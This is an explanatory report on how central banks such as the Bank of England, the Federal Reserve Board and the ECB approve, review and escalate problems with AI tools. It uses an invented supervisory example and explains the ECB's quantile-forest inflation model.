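# Human review, decision gates and escalation for AI used inside central banks

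## What do central banks use AI for, and what does keeping a human in the loop mean?

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and influences the terms on which everyone else borrows and lends. Its best-known task is monetary policy, in which a committee sets a short-term interest rate, usually to keep inflation low and steady. Central banks also monitor financial stability by looking for trouble at one bank or in one market that could spread to the rest. They run or oversee the payment systems through which banks settle with one another, and they compile statistics on lending, banking and cross-border flows. Many also supervise individual banks. Their supervisors read a bank's accounts and internal papers, question its managers and can order it to make changes.

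Staff across these areas have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft and search documents, forecast inflation, write code and look for odd entries in large data sets. Cova (2026) notes in *AI readiness in central banks* that interest has grown because the technology could support such a wide range of central-bank work. Central banks generally say that people remain responsible for every decision. How much this means in practice depends on who approves a tool for use, who checks its output and who is told when something looks wrong.

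Mistakes can do more harm at a central bank than at most employers. A supervisor's files hold a bank's unpublished losses and the central bank's private opinion of its management, and a leak could start a bank run. Markets react to single words in a central bank's statements, so a wrong figure in a published forecast can move bond prices before it is corrected. Central banks also act under statute. A bank that receives an order may challenge it in court, and a parliament may summon the governor to explain a decision. In the BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), a task force of central banks from seven countries in the Americas attributed the exposure to the sensitivity of the data and to central banks' position at the centre of financial markets. (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, serves central banks and hosts their joint committees.) In *Governance and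 implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks*, Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) warned that inaccurate or biased output could damage the credibility of institutions whose job includes producing figures that others trust.

### Three kinds of AI

Predictive machine learning is the oldest of the three in central banks. A computer adjusts a model's internal parameters until its outputs fit past outcomes, and analysts then apply the model to new data. The BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025) explains that the aim is accurate prediction, with less emphasis on how the model arrives at it. The European Central Bank (ECB) has used such a model, among other tools, to prepare its interest-rate decisions since late 2022, according to Investor.bg's *AI принуждава централните банки да преосмислят инфлацията и лихвените проценти*, a Bulgarian article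 that relays Euronews. The model uses about 60 indicators, from inflation expectations to financial conditions, and ECB staff update it several times a quarter. In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, it pointed to upward risks for core inflation, and the eventual figures were about 0.2 percentage points above the official projections. This is a short record, reported by the bank's own economists, but the predictions are easy to check because the actual inflation figures arrive a few months later.

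Generative AI produces new text, code or images from patterns in its training data. Its best-known form is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, a March 2026 overview by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, describes many projects, including one in which US Federal Reserve Board staff use a language model to extract information from banks' annual reports and financial statements. The project uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and the model writes an answer from them. A reader can then trace the answer to its source. The method lowers but does not remove the risk of hallucinations, which are false statements in plausible prose. These can be hard to catch, because a wrong sentence in fluent prose looks much like a right one and there may be no later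 statistic to check it against. The central banks' task force concluded that generative AI needs more human supervision than other technologies.

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps, using software tools, with limited human input. The ECB and the Bank of Thailand have shown how a chain of agents can fetch official statistics. If a user asks for last year's inflation rate in Germany and Thailand, one agent rewrites the question with an explicit year, another splits it into one query per country, and a third builds the database requests. Further agents can judge the quality of the result and write the reply. If the first agent picks the wrong year, the later steps may all run correctly and still return figures for that year, and the user has to notice the error from the reply alone.

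### How far adoption has gone

The newest figures suggest that AI has spread quickly among bank supervisors. *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*, from the trade publication Central Banking, gives results from its Supervision Benchmarks 2026. Of the 35 institutions that answered a question about their AI tools, 25.7% reported no use, so about three-quarters now use AI in supervision, up from 24.2% in the 2025 benchmark. The most common use was summarising documents. The threefold rise should be treated with some caution, because one institution changes the result by almost three percentage points in a sample this small, and a change in which institutions answered could account for part of the increase.

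Economists show a similar but more gradual trend. Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*, based on a benchmark of 31 institutions, reports that most central-bank economics departments now add machine learning or other AI to their traditional models, although time-series and semi-structural models remain the usual choice for forecasting. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*, respondents rated AI's effect on their work at an average of three out of five, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024.

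Few financial authorities have reached mature use of AI, though. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 130 central banks and other financial regulators. About 40% of them were still exploring AI and only 2% had reached the most advanced stage, where AI transforms operations, according to National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds*. Two in ten reported "advanced AI adoption", according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). Among financial firms, 40% put themselves in the top two stages. The sample mixes central banks with securities and insurance regulators, and the respondents graded themselves.

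The most detailed data on central banks alone are older. Between September and November 2024, the Irving Fisher Committee, the BIS-hosted forum for central-bank statistics, surveyed central banks in 60 jurisdictions. Araujo and colleagues found that 88% used generative AI, but only a quarter had several AI applications in full production, meaning routine daily operation. Another 63% had a few applications in production or only pilot projects, and 12% had none. These figures are compatible because a central bank counts as a user of generative AI if its staff translate and summarise with a chatbot, while a production system needs computing capacity, a budget and the agreement of several departments. Research and statistics had the most projects. Payments and the supervision of individual banks had few, despite high expectations for both, so if the 2026 benchmark is roughly right, supervision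 has since caught up quickly.

Central banks' reserve managers appear more hesitant. NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* (2025) covers a survey by a forum of monetary institutions, which found that AI is not a core part of operations at most central banks, though the working group behind the survey had only ten members.

These figures suggest that central banks use AI mostly to prepare for decisions. It summarises papers, finds passages and suggests forecasts, and then a person decides. This is partly reassuring, but when that person relies on an AI summary, the AI has already selected the facts they consider. A rule that covers only the final decision would not apply to that selection.

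### Gates, loops and escalation

In decision augmentation, AI informs or recommends and a person decides, while in decision automation, AI and rules decide without human involvement. The International Monetary Fund has recommended augmentation for supervisors, as Ambey reports in *IMF urges stronger AI safeguards as India deepens financial sector adoption*, and has warned that over-reliance on automated outputs can create blind spots. But augmentation is a broad category that includes both a forecaster who glances at a model after finishing her own estimate and a supervisor who has read only a machine's summary.

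Such cases differ in where people can step in. A decision gate is a point at which work stops until a named person or body decides whether it may continue. The two most important kinds are approval gates and review gates. An approval gate applies to a tool, which nobody may use, or use for a new purpose, until it is approved. A review gate applies to a particular output, such as one summary or forecast, which someone must clear before colleagues rely on it or the public sees it. A tool may be approved once and then produce ten thousand summaries. Approval means that the tool was judged good enough in general, but any one summary may still be wrong.

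An arrangement has a human in the loop when a person must approve an AI output or action before it takes effect. The central-bank literature uses the phrase more loosely. Araujo and colleagues, in the 2026 overview, apply it to any human verification of AI-generated answers, which they judge to be often necessary in supervision. Verification alone does not meet the stricter definition, because an analyst may check a summary after a manager has already acted on it, or spot an error but lack the power to hold anything up.

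With a human on the loop, the system acts within set limits while a person monitors it and can intervene. The usual reason for this arrangement is speed or volume, since nobody could approve each of several million payment messages a day. If the person does nothing, the system carries on, whereas with a human in the loop it waits for approval. Monitoring therefore depends on the person's attention, which false alarms wear down. The BIS told the G20 finance ministers that it is not uncommon for 95% or more of the alerts in commercial banks' money laundering checks to be false. Those checks mostly use simple fixed rules, so better models may reduce the share of false alerts, but the person monitoring them faces the same kind of task.

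An escalation path sets out which cases or faults go to a more senior person or body, who that is, and how fast. Without one, a reviewer can correct an error in the document she is checking while the same fault recurs in her colleagues' work.

### One summary, from approval to letter

In an invented example, a central bank supervises a mid-sized lender, Harbour Bank, and each quarter receives the papers for Harbour's board, about 400 pages. The supervisors want a generative tool to summarise them. In the latest set, the minutes record that the board noted a proposal to raise the bank's limit on commercial-property lending and sent it back for more work. The tool's summary will wrongly state that the board approved the proposal.

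1. Before anyone uploads a page, a committee decides whether the team may use the tool. This is the approval gate. The committee can refuse, or it can attach limits: summaries only, on the central bank's own servers, with no scoring of directors. If the team later wants the tool to rate how well boards challenge their managers, that is a new purpose and the team must come back.
2. Ines, the supervisor responsible for Harbour, decides whether these particular papers may go in. One annex holds legal advice that the committee's approval does not cover, so she leaves it out. She could also stop here and read the papers herself.
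3. The tool produces two pages, with a page reference for each statement. Ines must accept or reject them before they enter the team's file, which makes this a review gate. She opens the page behind the word "approved", sees that the board did no such thing, and rejects the sentence.
4. Under the central bank's escalation path, a false statement about a board's decision goes to the official who owns the tool within one working day, and that official can suspend it for everybody. The path also covers matters of substance. Had the papers suggested that Harbour was short of capital, Ines would have had to tell her head of department the same day, however calm the summary.
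5. Ines drafts a letter asking Harbour why the proposal reached the board without the risk committee's opinion. Her manager reads the draft at a second review gate and can send it back.
6. The head of department signs the letter, or declines to. After it leaves, the central bank can apologise for an error but can no longer prevent one.

Suppose instead that Ines is busy and approves the summary without checking it. She then writes a letter criticising Harbour for approving the higher limit. The manager compares the letter with the summary and finds that they match. The head of department sees that two colleagues have cleared the letter and signs it. Three people have now approved the false statement without opening the minutes. Later gates add protection only when someone at one of them goes back to the source, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough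 checking, makes that less likely.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. Suppose the summary is accurate but leaves out two paragraphs in which Harbour's chief risk officer objected to the proposal. The page references lead Ines only to material that the summary includes. To find the objection, she would have to read the papers, or at least a good sample of them, which would use up some of the time the tool was supposed to save. The committee at the approval gate could decide in advance how much reading it expects. Otherwise, Ines will probably read only as much as her workload allows.

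The central bank might also let the tool run overnight on the papers of every bank it supervises and file the summaries automatically, while Ines watches a list and deletes any that look wrong. This would move her from in the loop to on the loop for the summaries. The false sentence about Harbour would be in the file from the first night, and a colleague preparing a report on commercial property may copy it before Ines starts work. The letter would still be signed as before, so the central bank could still truthfully say that a person decides on every letter it sends.

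## Who decides whether an AI tool may be used, and are those rules followed?

Before Ines could upload a page of Harbour Bank's papers, a committee had to approve the summarising tool. Real central banks differ over who approves AI tools, what the approvers examine and how many uses they review. In January 2025 the BIS task force from the Americas, working for a forum of risk managers called the Consultative Group on Risk Management, proposed a process that any central bank could adopt. The proposal is not binding, but it sets out the steps in order, so it is a convenient standard for judging what the Bank of England, the US Federal Reserve and the ECB do.

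### The approval process

Senior managers first decide how much AI-related risk the central bank will accept, and for what benefits. The group calls this the AI risk profile. A multidisciplinary team then takes each proposed use through about six steps.

1. Identify the use. Staff describe what they want the tool to do, and the team checks that this serves the central bank's strategy. "Summarise board papers for the responsible supervisor" gives the team something to assess, while "help with supervision" does not.
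2. Classify it. The risk level depends on the sensitivity of the data behind the model, the data the tool can reach and the data it produces. Harbour's board papers are confidential, so the summariser would rank high.
3. Choose controls. The team decides which safeguards the use needs, takes account of any outside supplier, and compares the remaining risk with the risk profile. It can refuse the tool here.
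4. Build and test. Staff put the controls in place, test them and adapt the computer systems if necessary.
5. Deploy. The tool goes into service under the central bank's ordinary risk procedures.
6. Monitor. Staff watch how the tool performs for as long as it runs.

Sensitivity is a natural way for central banks to classify tools, since they hold many secrets and already label their documents by confidentiality, but it is a weaker guide to how much a tool's output matters. Suppose a central bank uses a model trained only on banks' published accounts to choose which banks to inspect. The model could pass with a low rating because none of its data is secret, yet a bank that it wrongly ranks as safe may go without an inspection for a year. The group partly covers this gap by separately advising central banks to start with internal processes that are not critical to their functions, but a central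 bank that applied only the sensitivity test would miss the risk.

The group also treats everyday tools more lightly than newly built ones. It considers a bought-in assistant used on non-sensitive material generally less risky than a new project, partly because an existing product is stable and predictable. This is doubtful for generative AI, since the group warns in the same report that these tools may answer similar questions inconsistently and that suppliers can change their terms without notice. It also recommends extra validation and authorisation for generative AI even in lower-risk uses, so a central bank that approves everyday chatbots without these checks is following only part of the advice.

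Around the approval process the group places ten actions. A central bank should:

1. set up an AI committee with members from different disciplines;
2. define principles for responsible use;
3. write an AI framework and update existing guidance;
4. keep an inventory of AI tools;
5. map the tools to the processes and people they affect;
6. assess risks and controls in detail;
7. monitor the tools regularly;
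8. report anomalies and incidents to the committee;
9. train staff;
10. keep revising the framework.

An existing committee can take on the job if its members are senior enough. Most of the other actions probably depend on the inventory, since nobody can monitor or audit a tool they don't know about. The group writes that these actions have proven useful to central banks, but it offers no supporting results, such as how many tools committees refused or which faults monitoring caught.

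It is more specific about what to forbid. Its examples of prohibited practices include training generative models on sensitive information, letting them modify their own algorithms, using them in critical processes before staff have calibrated them well, and publishing AI-generated documents without proper review because the matter is urgent. The last prohibition is important because a central bank has the strongest reason to skip a review during a crisis, when it also has the most to lose from an error.

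### Three lines of defence

The group wants central banks to divide this work using the three lines of defence, which banks and central banks already apply to other risks. The first line owns a risk, the second sets standards and challenges the first, and the third audits independently. The table gives examples for Harbour, an invented tool.

| Line | Who this would usually be | What the BIS group expects of it | At Harbour's supervisor |
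|---|---|---|---|
| First | The department that uses the tool and the staff who run it | Find worthwhile uses, assess their risks, install and test technical controls, monitor performance, train users | Ines's department compares trial summaries with board papers that its staff have read in full |
| Second | Risk management and compliance | Write the AI policies and the method for assessing risk, check that uses fit the risk profile, challenge the first line's assessments | A risk officer asks why the trial covered only small banks with short board papers |
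| Third | Internal audit | Audit the security, fairness, transparency and ethics of AI models, and recommend better controls and policies | An auditor takes twenty approved summaries and checks whether anyone opened the original pages |

The division addresses a conflict of interest, because the first line makes the initial risk assessment and is also the department that wants the tool. The second line can correct for this only if its staff know enough about AI to disagree. Many central banks cannot be sure of having such staff, as Araujo and colleagues found that a shortage of skills was one of the main barriers to adoption. If the few people who understand the technology all work on building it, the second line may approve assessments that it is unable to test.

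### The Bank of England's rules

The Bank of England gives much of the decision to the people who will use the tool. In *Data governance to set us free*, a speech he gave as the Bank's data chief, Benford (2025) said that its AI policy should let teams make their own decisions about AI tools, to avoid a bottleneck at the centre.

The Bank bases its approach on seven principles with the acronym TRUSTED. The Bank of England, in *The Bank's artificial intelligence (AI) strategy* (2025), defines them as follows:

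- **Targeted:** the tool has a clear business purpose tied to the Bank's mission.
- **Reliable:** it performs to a high standard and draws on good data.
- **Understood:** staff know how it behaves in its intended use and document its limitations.
- **Secure:** it protects data, systems and users from misuse.
- **Tested:** staff test both the technology and its effect on human behaviour and decisions, including under stress.
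- **Ethical:** it is fair, transparent and accountable, among other things.
- **Durable:** it remains effective when conditions and patterns of use change.

The testing principle is the most interesting for human review. Most software tests show whether a program works, but a test of this kind could show whether Ines still opens the minutes when she has six summaries to clear before lunch. The approving body could then refuse a tool that is accurate but makes its users careless. The Bank does not report results from any such test in the strategy.

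Benford described five elements of the policy. The Bank keeps a list of approved tools, each with prescribed uses. It prohibits certain other tools and bars any use of AI in certain business activities. It does not use AI to make decisions. Existing policies still apply, and an ethics framework helps staff judge whether a proposed use is safe, especially a riskier one that involves sensitive data. Finally, the policy allows for change, because new tools will soon let people without technical training build their own AI applications. Benford said the Bank was taking its time over that.

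In practice, an employee who wants an approved tool for a prescribed use can go ahead, while someone with a riskier idea works through a self-assessment, which comes with a guide to escalation. An AI governance committee, co-chaired by the chief data officer and the chief information officer, oversees both routes. It is apparently the body that Benford had called the AI and Data Ethics Committee, which met monthly. According to the Bank of England, the committee runs the governance framework, writes policies, manages risk areas and advises departments on ethics and safety. Its published duties do not include approving individual tools.

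The Bank calls this a federated model, in which departments get as much autonomy as possible and the centre supplies rules, technology and support. This has advantages, because a supervisor knows better than a central committee what harm a wrong summary would do, and a committee that meets once a month would soon have a backlog. But a self-assessment depends on the honesty of the person who wants the tool, and the two chairs lead the data and technology areas, which help to build AI products. The strategy does not give a veto to a separate risk function, such as the second line in the BIS group's model.

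The Bank's staff have registered more than 2,000 datasets, but Benford conceded that the Bank had struggled to get departments to manage them consistently. Each team benefits when others document their data but has little reason to document its own. The same incentive applies to AI projects. In August 2025 the Bank was still planning its central repository of all AI projects, while access to AI tools was spreading fast. More than 1,000 staff had general AI assistants in May, and by August, according to the Bank of England, every employee could use Microsoft's Copilot.

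### Does the Bank of England let AI make decisions?

The Bank of England's rule that it does not use AI to make decisions is in tension with the strategy it published three months later. The strategy's priorities include AI products for decision augmentation and, "where appropriate", decision automation to support specific tasks. According to its glossary, automation here means "without any human involvement".

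Both statements can be accurate, because Benford was describing the policy in force in May 2025 and the strategy concerns what the Bank wants to build. The strategy does not identify any decision that AI already makes at the Bank. The glossary's examples, dynamic pricing and fraud detection, are generic.

Read as rules, the two statements cannot both hold without some qualification. If the Bank ever automates a decision in the sense used in its glossary, it must either amend the policy or read "decisions" narrowly, to cover interest rates and orders to banks but not routine tasks. The narrow reading is plausible and may well be what the Bank intends, but the Bank would still need to define which tasks count as routine. For example, it has a model that checks whether the data submitted by supervised firms are plausible. If a future version sent doubtful returns back to firms by itself, Bank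 staff might regard this as a clerical step, while the firm that has to redo the work might call it a decision. Neither document defines a decision or gives a test for when automation is appropriate, so two conscientious teams could reach opposite answers about the same tool.

### The Federal Reserve Board's approvals

The Federal Reserve Board, which governs the US central bank, centralises more of the approval process. Its *Compliance plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, last updated in October 2025, describes how the Board follows the rules for AI in federal agencies set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. Everyone who uses AI in connection with Board work must document the use and submit it to a central AI Program team, which checks it against the Board's AI policy, records it in an inventory and decides whether to approve it. The rules also apply to the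 regional Reserve Banks when they carry out functions the Board has delegated to them.

A use that counts as high-impact also needs the explicit approval of the chief AI officer. OMB applies the term to AI that could have significant impacts when deployed. The Board's staff identify such uses in three stages:

1. They ask whether the use is only experimental, such as basic research or a test of what a model can do. If it is operational, it could serve as the principal basis for a decision or action, and the review continues.
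2. They compare it with OMB's list of purposes that it presumes to be high-impact.
3. They decide whether it meets OMB's definition.

A high-impact use then goes through an assessment of its data, purpose, security and testing, and of the harm it could do to civil rights, civil liberties, safety or privacy. The chief AI officer can waive some of the required safeguards in limited circumstances, but must document the reasons and review the waiver every year.

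These gates are clear, and the Board publishes enough to show what has passed through them. The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists 38 individual uses, of which 16 were in operation, 7 were pilots and 15 were not yet deployed. The Board classified none of them as high-impact. The published table has a column for its reasons for each classification, but the entry is "n/a" in all 38 rows.

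This is easy to accept for most of the list. A search engine that retrieves documents for bank examiners, or a tool that reads column headings in PDF files, is unlikely to hurt anyone's rights. This is harder to accept for the risk-rating model that the Board has operated since October 2023 for community banks, which are small, mostly local lenders. The model's stated purpose is to improve how the Board sorts these banks by risk and to tailor how intensively examiners look at each one. A second model, which sorts banks into high, moderate and low risk, has remained a pilot since October 2019.

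The classification is defensible. Examiners may treat the rating as one input among several, in which case it is not the principal basis for any decision. The effects also fall mainly on banks, while the Board's assessment criteria centre on rights, safety and privacy, and the Board may have had no duty to fill in the column. Even so, an outsider cannot tell at which of the three stages the model dropped out, or how often examiners depart from its rating. CNA's *Fed's Waller says central bank deploying AI tech cautiously* reports that in February 2026 Fed governor Christopher Waller named human accountability for decisions as one condition for using AI. The inventory entry for the risk-rating model does not identify who is accountable or at what point that person decides.

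Of the 23 AI uses in operation or on trial, 22 had an authorisation to operate, the formal security permission to run a system. The exception was a pilot at the office of the Board's inspector general that transcribes recordings from body-worn cameras. A designated member of that office must approve each transcript before it becomes final.

The inventory has much less information on chatbots. Only two of the 38 entries, the camera system and an assistant that answers questions about staff benefits, are generative AI. Yet in a separate list of common uses, the Federal Reserve Board reports between 1,001 and 5,000 users or licences for each of several tasks, including first drafts, summaries of long reports and code. Federal rules do not require project-level reporting for routine uses like these. A tool like Ines's might therefore appear publicly only within a line about summarising reports,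 without showing that somebody was using it on a bank's board papers. The Board's own staff should know more if users document each use as the policy requires.

The Federal Reserve Board's structure also departs from the three lines of defence. The Board expects its chief AI officer to promote AI adoption, approve high-impact uses and check that the safeguards work. The risk-management team that oversees those safeguards belongs to the same programme that decides on approvals. Compliance offices take part through a working group, and technical knowledge is easier to find inside the programme. But an officer whose success depends partly on adoption has a reason to find the safeguards adequate.

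On 30 October 2026, following an executive order, the Federal Reserve Board replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where appropriate. The official in charge of the programme is now the chief super intelligence officer, and the Board has retitled its compliance plan *Super Intelligence (SI) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum*. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the order changes federal vocabulary but not existing law.

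### Risk assessments at the ECB

At the ECB, every AI application needs an internal operational risk assessment, a check on what could go wrong through failures of people, processes or systems. This comes from a summary by the consultancy iason (2025) of remarks by the ECB supervisor Pedro Machado, who also named five risks from AI: inaccurate output, loss of skills among staff, lack of explainability, cyber threats, and AI-generated content in the ECB's dealings with banks. *AI Principles*, ecbwatch's commentary on Machado's views, contrasts his insistence that AI does not replace human judgement or staff with the ECB's advice to commercial banks to save money by automating work.

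Assessing every application would avoid one weakness of the American system, in which a use can escape scrutiny by falling outside a category such as "high-impact". It would also take more work, and people who fill in many forms for harmless tools may stop thinking about their answers. An assessment works as a decision gate only if somebody can refuse the tool because of it. The second-hand accounts are not detailed enough to show how often, if ever, the ECB refuses a tool on this basis.

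### What most central banks had in place

The Bank of England, the Federal Reserve and the ECB are among the largest central banks, with enough staff to run committees and keep inventories. Most central banks surveyed by the Irving Fisher Committee in late 2024 had no finished policy for using AI. Araujo and colleagues found that 32% had none and another 33% were still writing one. About 30% had a policy for internal use, and 5% had published theirs.

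If the same institutions answered both questions, at least 53% must have been using generative AI before they had a finished AI policy, since 88% already used it. Other rules, such as those on confidential documents, would still have applied. But these institutions had not yet settled the questions an AI policy is meant to answer, such as which purposes are acceptable and who approves new ones.

Restrictions came sooner than policies. Three-quarters of respondents restricted the use of AI tools, so at least 40% did so without a finished policy, on the same assumption. Some filtered websites to block outside services or banned AI tools in restricted areas. Others allowed staff to use confidential information with AI only in secure, separate environments, often without internet access. This order makes sense because an IT department can block a website in an afternoon, while a policy needs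 the agreement of several departments. But blocking some tools gives staff no guidance on what they may do with the others.

Most projects also developed outside any central unit. Business areas developed them in 68% of central banks, while a dedicated unit was in charge in 20% and the chief data officer coordinated the work in 12%. This need not mean a lack of control, since the Bank of England's departments also develop their own uses under common rules. It is therefore important whether the other central banks had a central body to write and enforce such rules, but the survey report is confusing on this point.

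Araujo and colleagues write that 39% of central banks had a central AI structure and that more than half had not yet established any AI governance function. Their chart matches the first figure, with 25% having a central structure outside the IT department and 14% having one inside it. But it shows only 39% with nothing in place, while 10% had a decentralised arrangement and 12% answered "other". "More than half" matches the chart only if one counts the "other" group as having no governance, which makes 51%, and the report does not explain why one should. It is safer to say that about two in five had a central structure, about two in five had nothing, and the rest had a decentralised arrangement or answered "other".

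Around half of central banks in emerging economies lacked dedicated AI guidelines, and many did not plan to write any, whereas most of those in advanced economies had at least begun writing them. Only 28% of central banks in emerging economies had a body to coordinate AI across the institution, compared with 52% in advanced economies. Yet about half expected to spend at least 5% of their budget on AI within three years, compared with less than a quarter in advanced economies.

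Lack of expertise cannot be the whole explanation. Five of the seven countries behind the BIS group's proposal (Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru) are emerging economies under the survey's definition. An official of the Bank of Mexico co-led the task force, so the bank helped to write one of the more detailed approval processes available to central banks. However, the group's report is guidance for others and does not describe the rules that the Bank of Mexico applies to its own staff.

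The survey is two years old, and some of the central banks that were drafting policies have presumably finished them. It also measured only whether a policy existed, so it doesn't show whether anyone followed it.

### Tools that nobody approved

Staff can bypass an approval gate by using an AI tool without telling anyone, which specialists call shadow AI. For example, an analyst with a deadline might paste a draft into a public chatbot to improve it. For a central bank, the most serious danger is that confidential text ends up on an outside company's servers. The analyst's manager also won't know that the draft needs the checks required for machine-written text.

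The BIS group suggests that central banks look for unapproved tools by analysing network traffic to the main public AI platforms, and then decide how to deal with each use they find. It also suggests blocking public models except for activities that carry no risk. Under its own plan, the Federal Reserve Board monitors its systems for unusual activity, displays warnings about impermissible use and can shut down non-compliant AI. Users who break the rules may lose access to the Board's computers or face disciplinary action.

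These measures work best against the most obvious kinds of unapproved use. Traffic analysis cannot detect a chatbot that an employee uses on their own phone over a mobile connection. It also does little to detect staff using an approved tool for an unapproved purpose. If one of Ines's colleagues asked the summariser to rate Harbour's directors, which the committee had ruled out, the traffic would look like that of any other request. Someone would have to read the request to notice. Suppliers also add AI features to software that a central bank already owns, so staff may start using AI without choosing to.

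The group does not estimate how common unapproved use is, and its recommendations are not evidence that central banks follow them. If a central bank has found no violations, its staff may be following the rules, or it may have checked only its own network. Anonymous staff surveys and checks on a sample of documents would help measure unapproved use, though staff have an obvious reason to under-report it in surveys.

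Another response is to make approved tools more attractive. An employee with a good AI assistant on her work computer has less reason to use an unapproved one on her phone, so the Bank of England's wide distribution of Copilot may improve compliance. Benford also argued that people hold back from useful innovation when they do not know what is allowed or how to get a decision. He reported time savings of 5–10% for general users of AI assistants but gave no figure for unapproved use before or after the rollout, so its effect on compliance is unknown.

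### Can old risk frameworks handle AI?

The BIS group did not identify any entirely new approach to managing AI risks, and it recommends that central banks adapt the mechanisms they have. Central banks already classify information, vet suppliers, plan for breakdowns and investigate incidents. Adding AI to these procedures avoids a second set of committees with overlapping duties, and staff are more likely to follow rules they already know.

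The argument is strong for confidentiality. A rule against sending secret documents to an outside company applies to a chatbot much as it applies to e-mail. The survey suggests that central banks found this part easiest, since many of them restricted tools before they had an AI policy. The argument is weaker for general-purpose tools. A traditional approval concerns a system with a fairly stable function. Testers can check whether a payment system settles payments correctly, but no single test covers a chatbot that can both translate a speech and compare two banks' capital plans. The chatbot's supplier may also replace the underlying model after the approval, which raises the question of when the central bank must approve the tool again.

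A central bank can adapt to this by approving each tool together with a purpose. The Bank of England lists approved tools with prescribed uses, and the Federal Reserve Board requires staff to submit every use. But thousands of people with a chatbot will think of new purposes every week, and no central team can study them all. The Federal Reserve Board is developing a framework that matches the level of approval to the level of risk, so that lower levels of the organisation can approve more uses. That should shorten the queue, but it makes the initial risk rating more important, because a use wrongly rated as low-risk may never reach the people who would have refused it.

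## How are AI-assisted research and forecasts reviewed before they reach an interest-rate decision?

Even after staff get approval to run a forecasting model, someone must decide how to use each forecast. For interest rates, this is hard for outsiders to follow because the committee votes on a rate, not on a model's output. Before the vote, economists compare the forecast with others, adjust it and condense it for a briefing. The ECB's machine-learning model of inflation is a useful example because ECB economists have published its method, a test covering two decades and an account of its performance in 2025.

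### From the data to the vote

The ECB's Governing Council, made up of the ECB's six-member Executive Board and the governors of the national central banks, sets interest rates for the euro area. ECB economists produce projections of inflation and growth every quarter, in some quarters with colleagues from the national central banks. According to the ECB's *Economic Bulletin Issue 8, 2025* (2025), rate decisions depend on both the inflation outlook and the risks around it, meaning the chance that inflation will turn out higher or lower than projected. A warning about risks can therefore matter even if the projection stays the same.

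| Link | What happens | Who can change or drop the result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Economists choose the indicators and prepare them for the model | The economists who maintain the model, by adding, removing or correcting a series |
| Model | The model turns the indicators into a range for future inflation | The same economists, by changing its settings or running it again |
| Staff judgement | Forecasters combine several models with their own knowledge of events | The forecasting staff, by adopting the result, moving towards it or ignoring it |
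| Briefing | Senior staff and the Executive Board prepare the meeting | Whoever selects the forecasts and charts that council members see |
| Vote | The Governing Council sets the rate | Each member, by giving the forecast as much or as little weight as they like |

The last column is an inference from who does the work at each link. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026), a post on the ECB's blog, does not name anyone with the formal power to discard one of the model's results. If nobody holds that power, the chain has many reviewers but no review gate for this model, and a result can drop out because no one passes it on, without anyone rejecting it.

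Outsiders also can't easily tell when a model moves from experiment to routine use. Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz (2025), in *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world*, called the ECB's machine-learning tools for forecasting economic growth experimental. Arce and colleagues cite the same article when they write that the inflation model's method has joined the toolkit for estimating current growth. These descriptions can both be true if economists look at experimental results while preparing for a meeting, but then a result labelled experimental can still reach a decision.

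### How the model turns 60 indicators into a range

The model is a quantile regression forest. Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, in *Density forecasts of inflation*, the working paper behind it, first measure inflation over a horizon of h months:

π_h(t) = (12/h) × [ln P(t) − ln P(t−h)]

Here P is the price index, ln is the natural logarithm, and the factor 12/h converts the change into an annual rate. If the index rises from 100 to 100.6 in three months, inflation is 4 × 0.006, or about 2.4% a year. The model then relates this rate to what forecasters could have known h months earlier:

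π_h(t) = m(past monthly inflation up to t−h; indicators x up to t−h) + error

The 60 indicators in x include cost pressures, such as wages and commodity prices, and measures of economic activity. Economists forecast inflation h months ahead by putting today's values into the same function m.

Most forecasting models assume a fixed form for m, usually a straight line, in which an extra point of wage growth always adds the same amount to inflation. The forest instead builds m from regression trees. One tree might first separate months in which firms expected to raise prices from the rest, then divide each group by wage growth, and so on. Each final group, or leaf, must contain at least ten past observations. The current month falls into one leaf, with past months that resembled it.

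A single decision tree tends to fit noise in the data, so the model grows 500 of them. Each tree uses a different random sample of past months and considers only a random third of the variables at each split. The trees therefore make different mistakes, which partly cancel when the model combines their predictions.

An ordinary forest would average the inflation rates in the leaves and return one number. A quantile forest keeps the whole spread. Let F(y) be the share of past outcomes in the matching leaves, suitably weighted, with inflation at or below y. The quantile for a probability α is then:

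q(α) = the lowest y for which F(y) ≥ α

The ECB plots the range from the 16th percentile of the model's inflation forecast, q(0.16), to the 84th, q(0.84), so the model implies a 68% chance that inflation will fall within it. If an official projection sits at the lower edge, the implied chance that inflation will be higher than projected is 84%, which economists call an upside risk.

Because the quantiles come from past outcomes, the forest has little basis for predicting inflation higher than any in its data. In Lenza and colleagues' tests on 2002 to 2022, both the forest and a combination of 500 linear models had difficulty with the inflation surge at the end. The linear models did better around the 2007–09 financial crisis, while the forest adapted faster to the decade of low inflation before the pandemic. Their accuracy was similar over the whole period, and Lenza and colleagues recommended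 the forest as a complement to existing methods. A reviewer at the ECB therefore needs more than the forest's range to judge which kind of period the economy is in.

### What happened to the 2025 warnings?

Arce and colleagues compared the model's ranges for each quarter of 2025 with the official projections of core inflation, which leaves out energy and food. In the second and fourth quarters, when the model gave its two correct warnings, the range lay mostly or entirely above the projections. The projections were more accurate when they were closer to the middle of the range.

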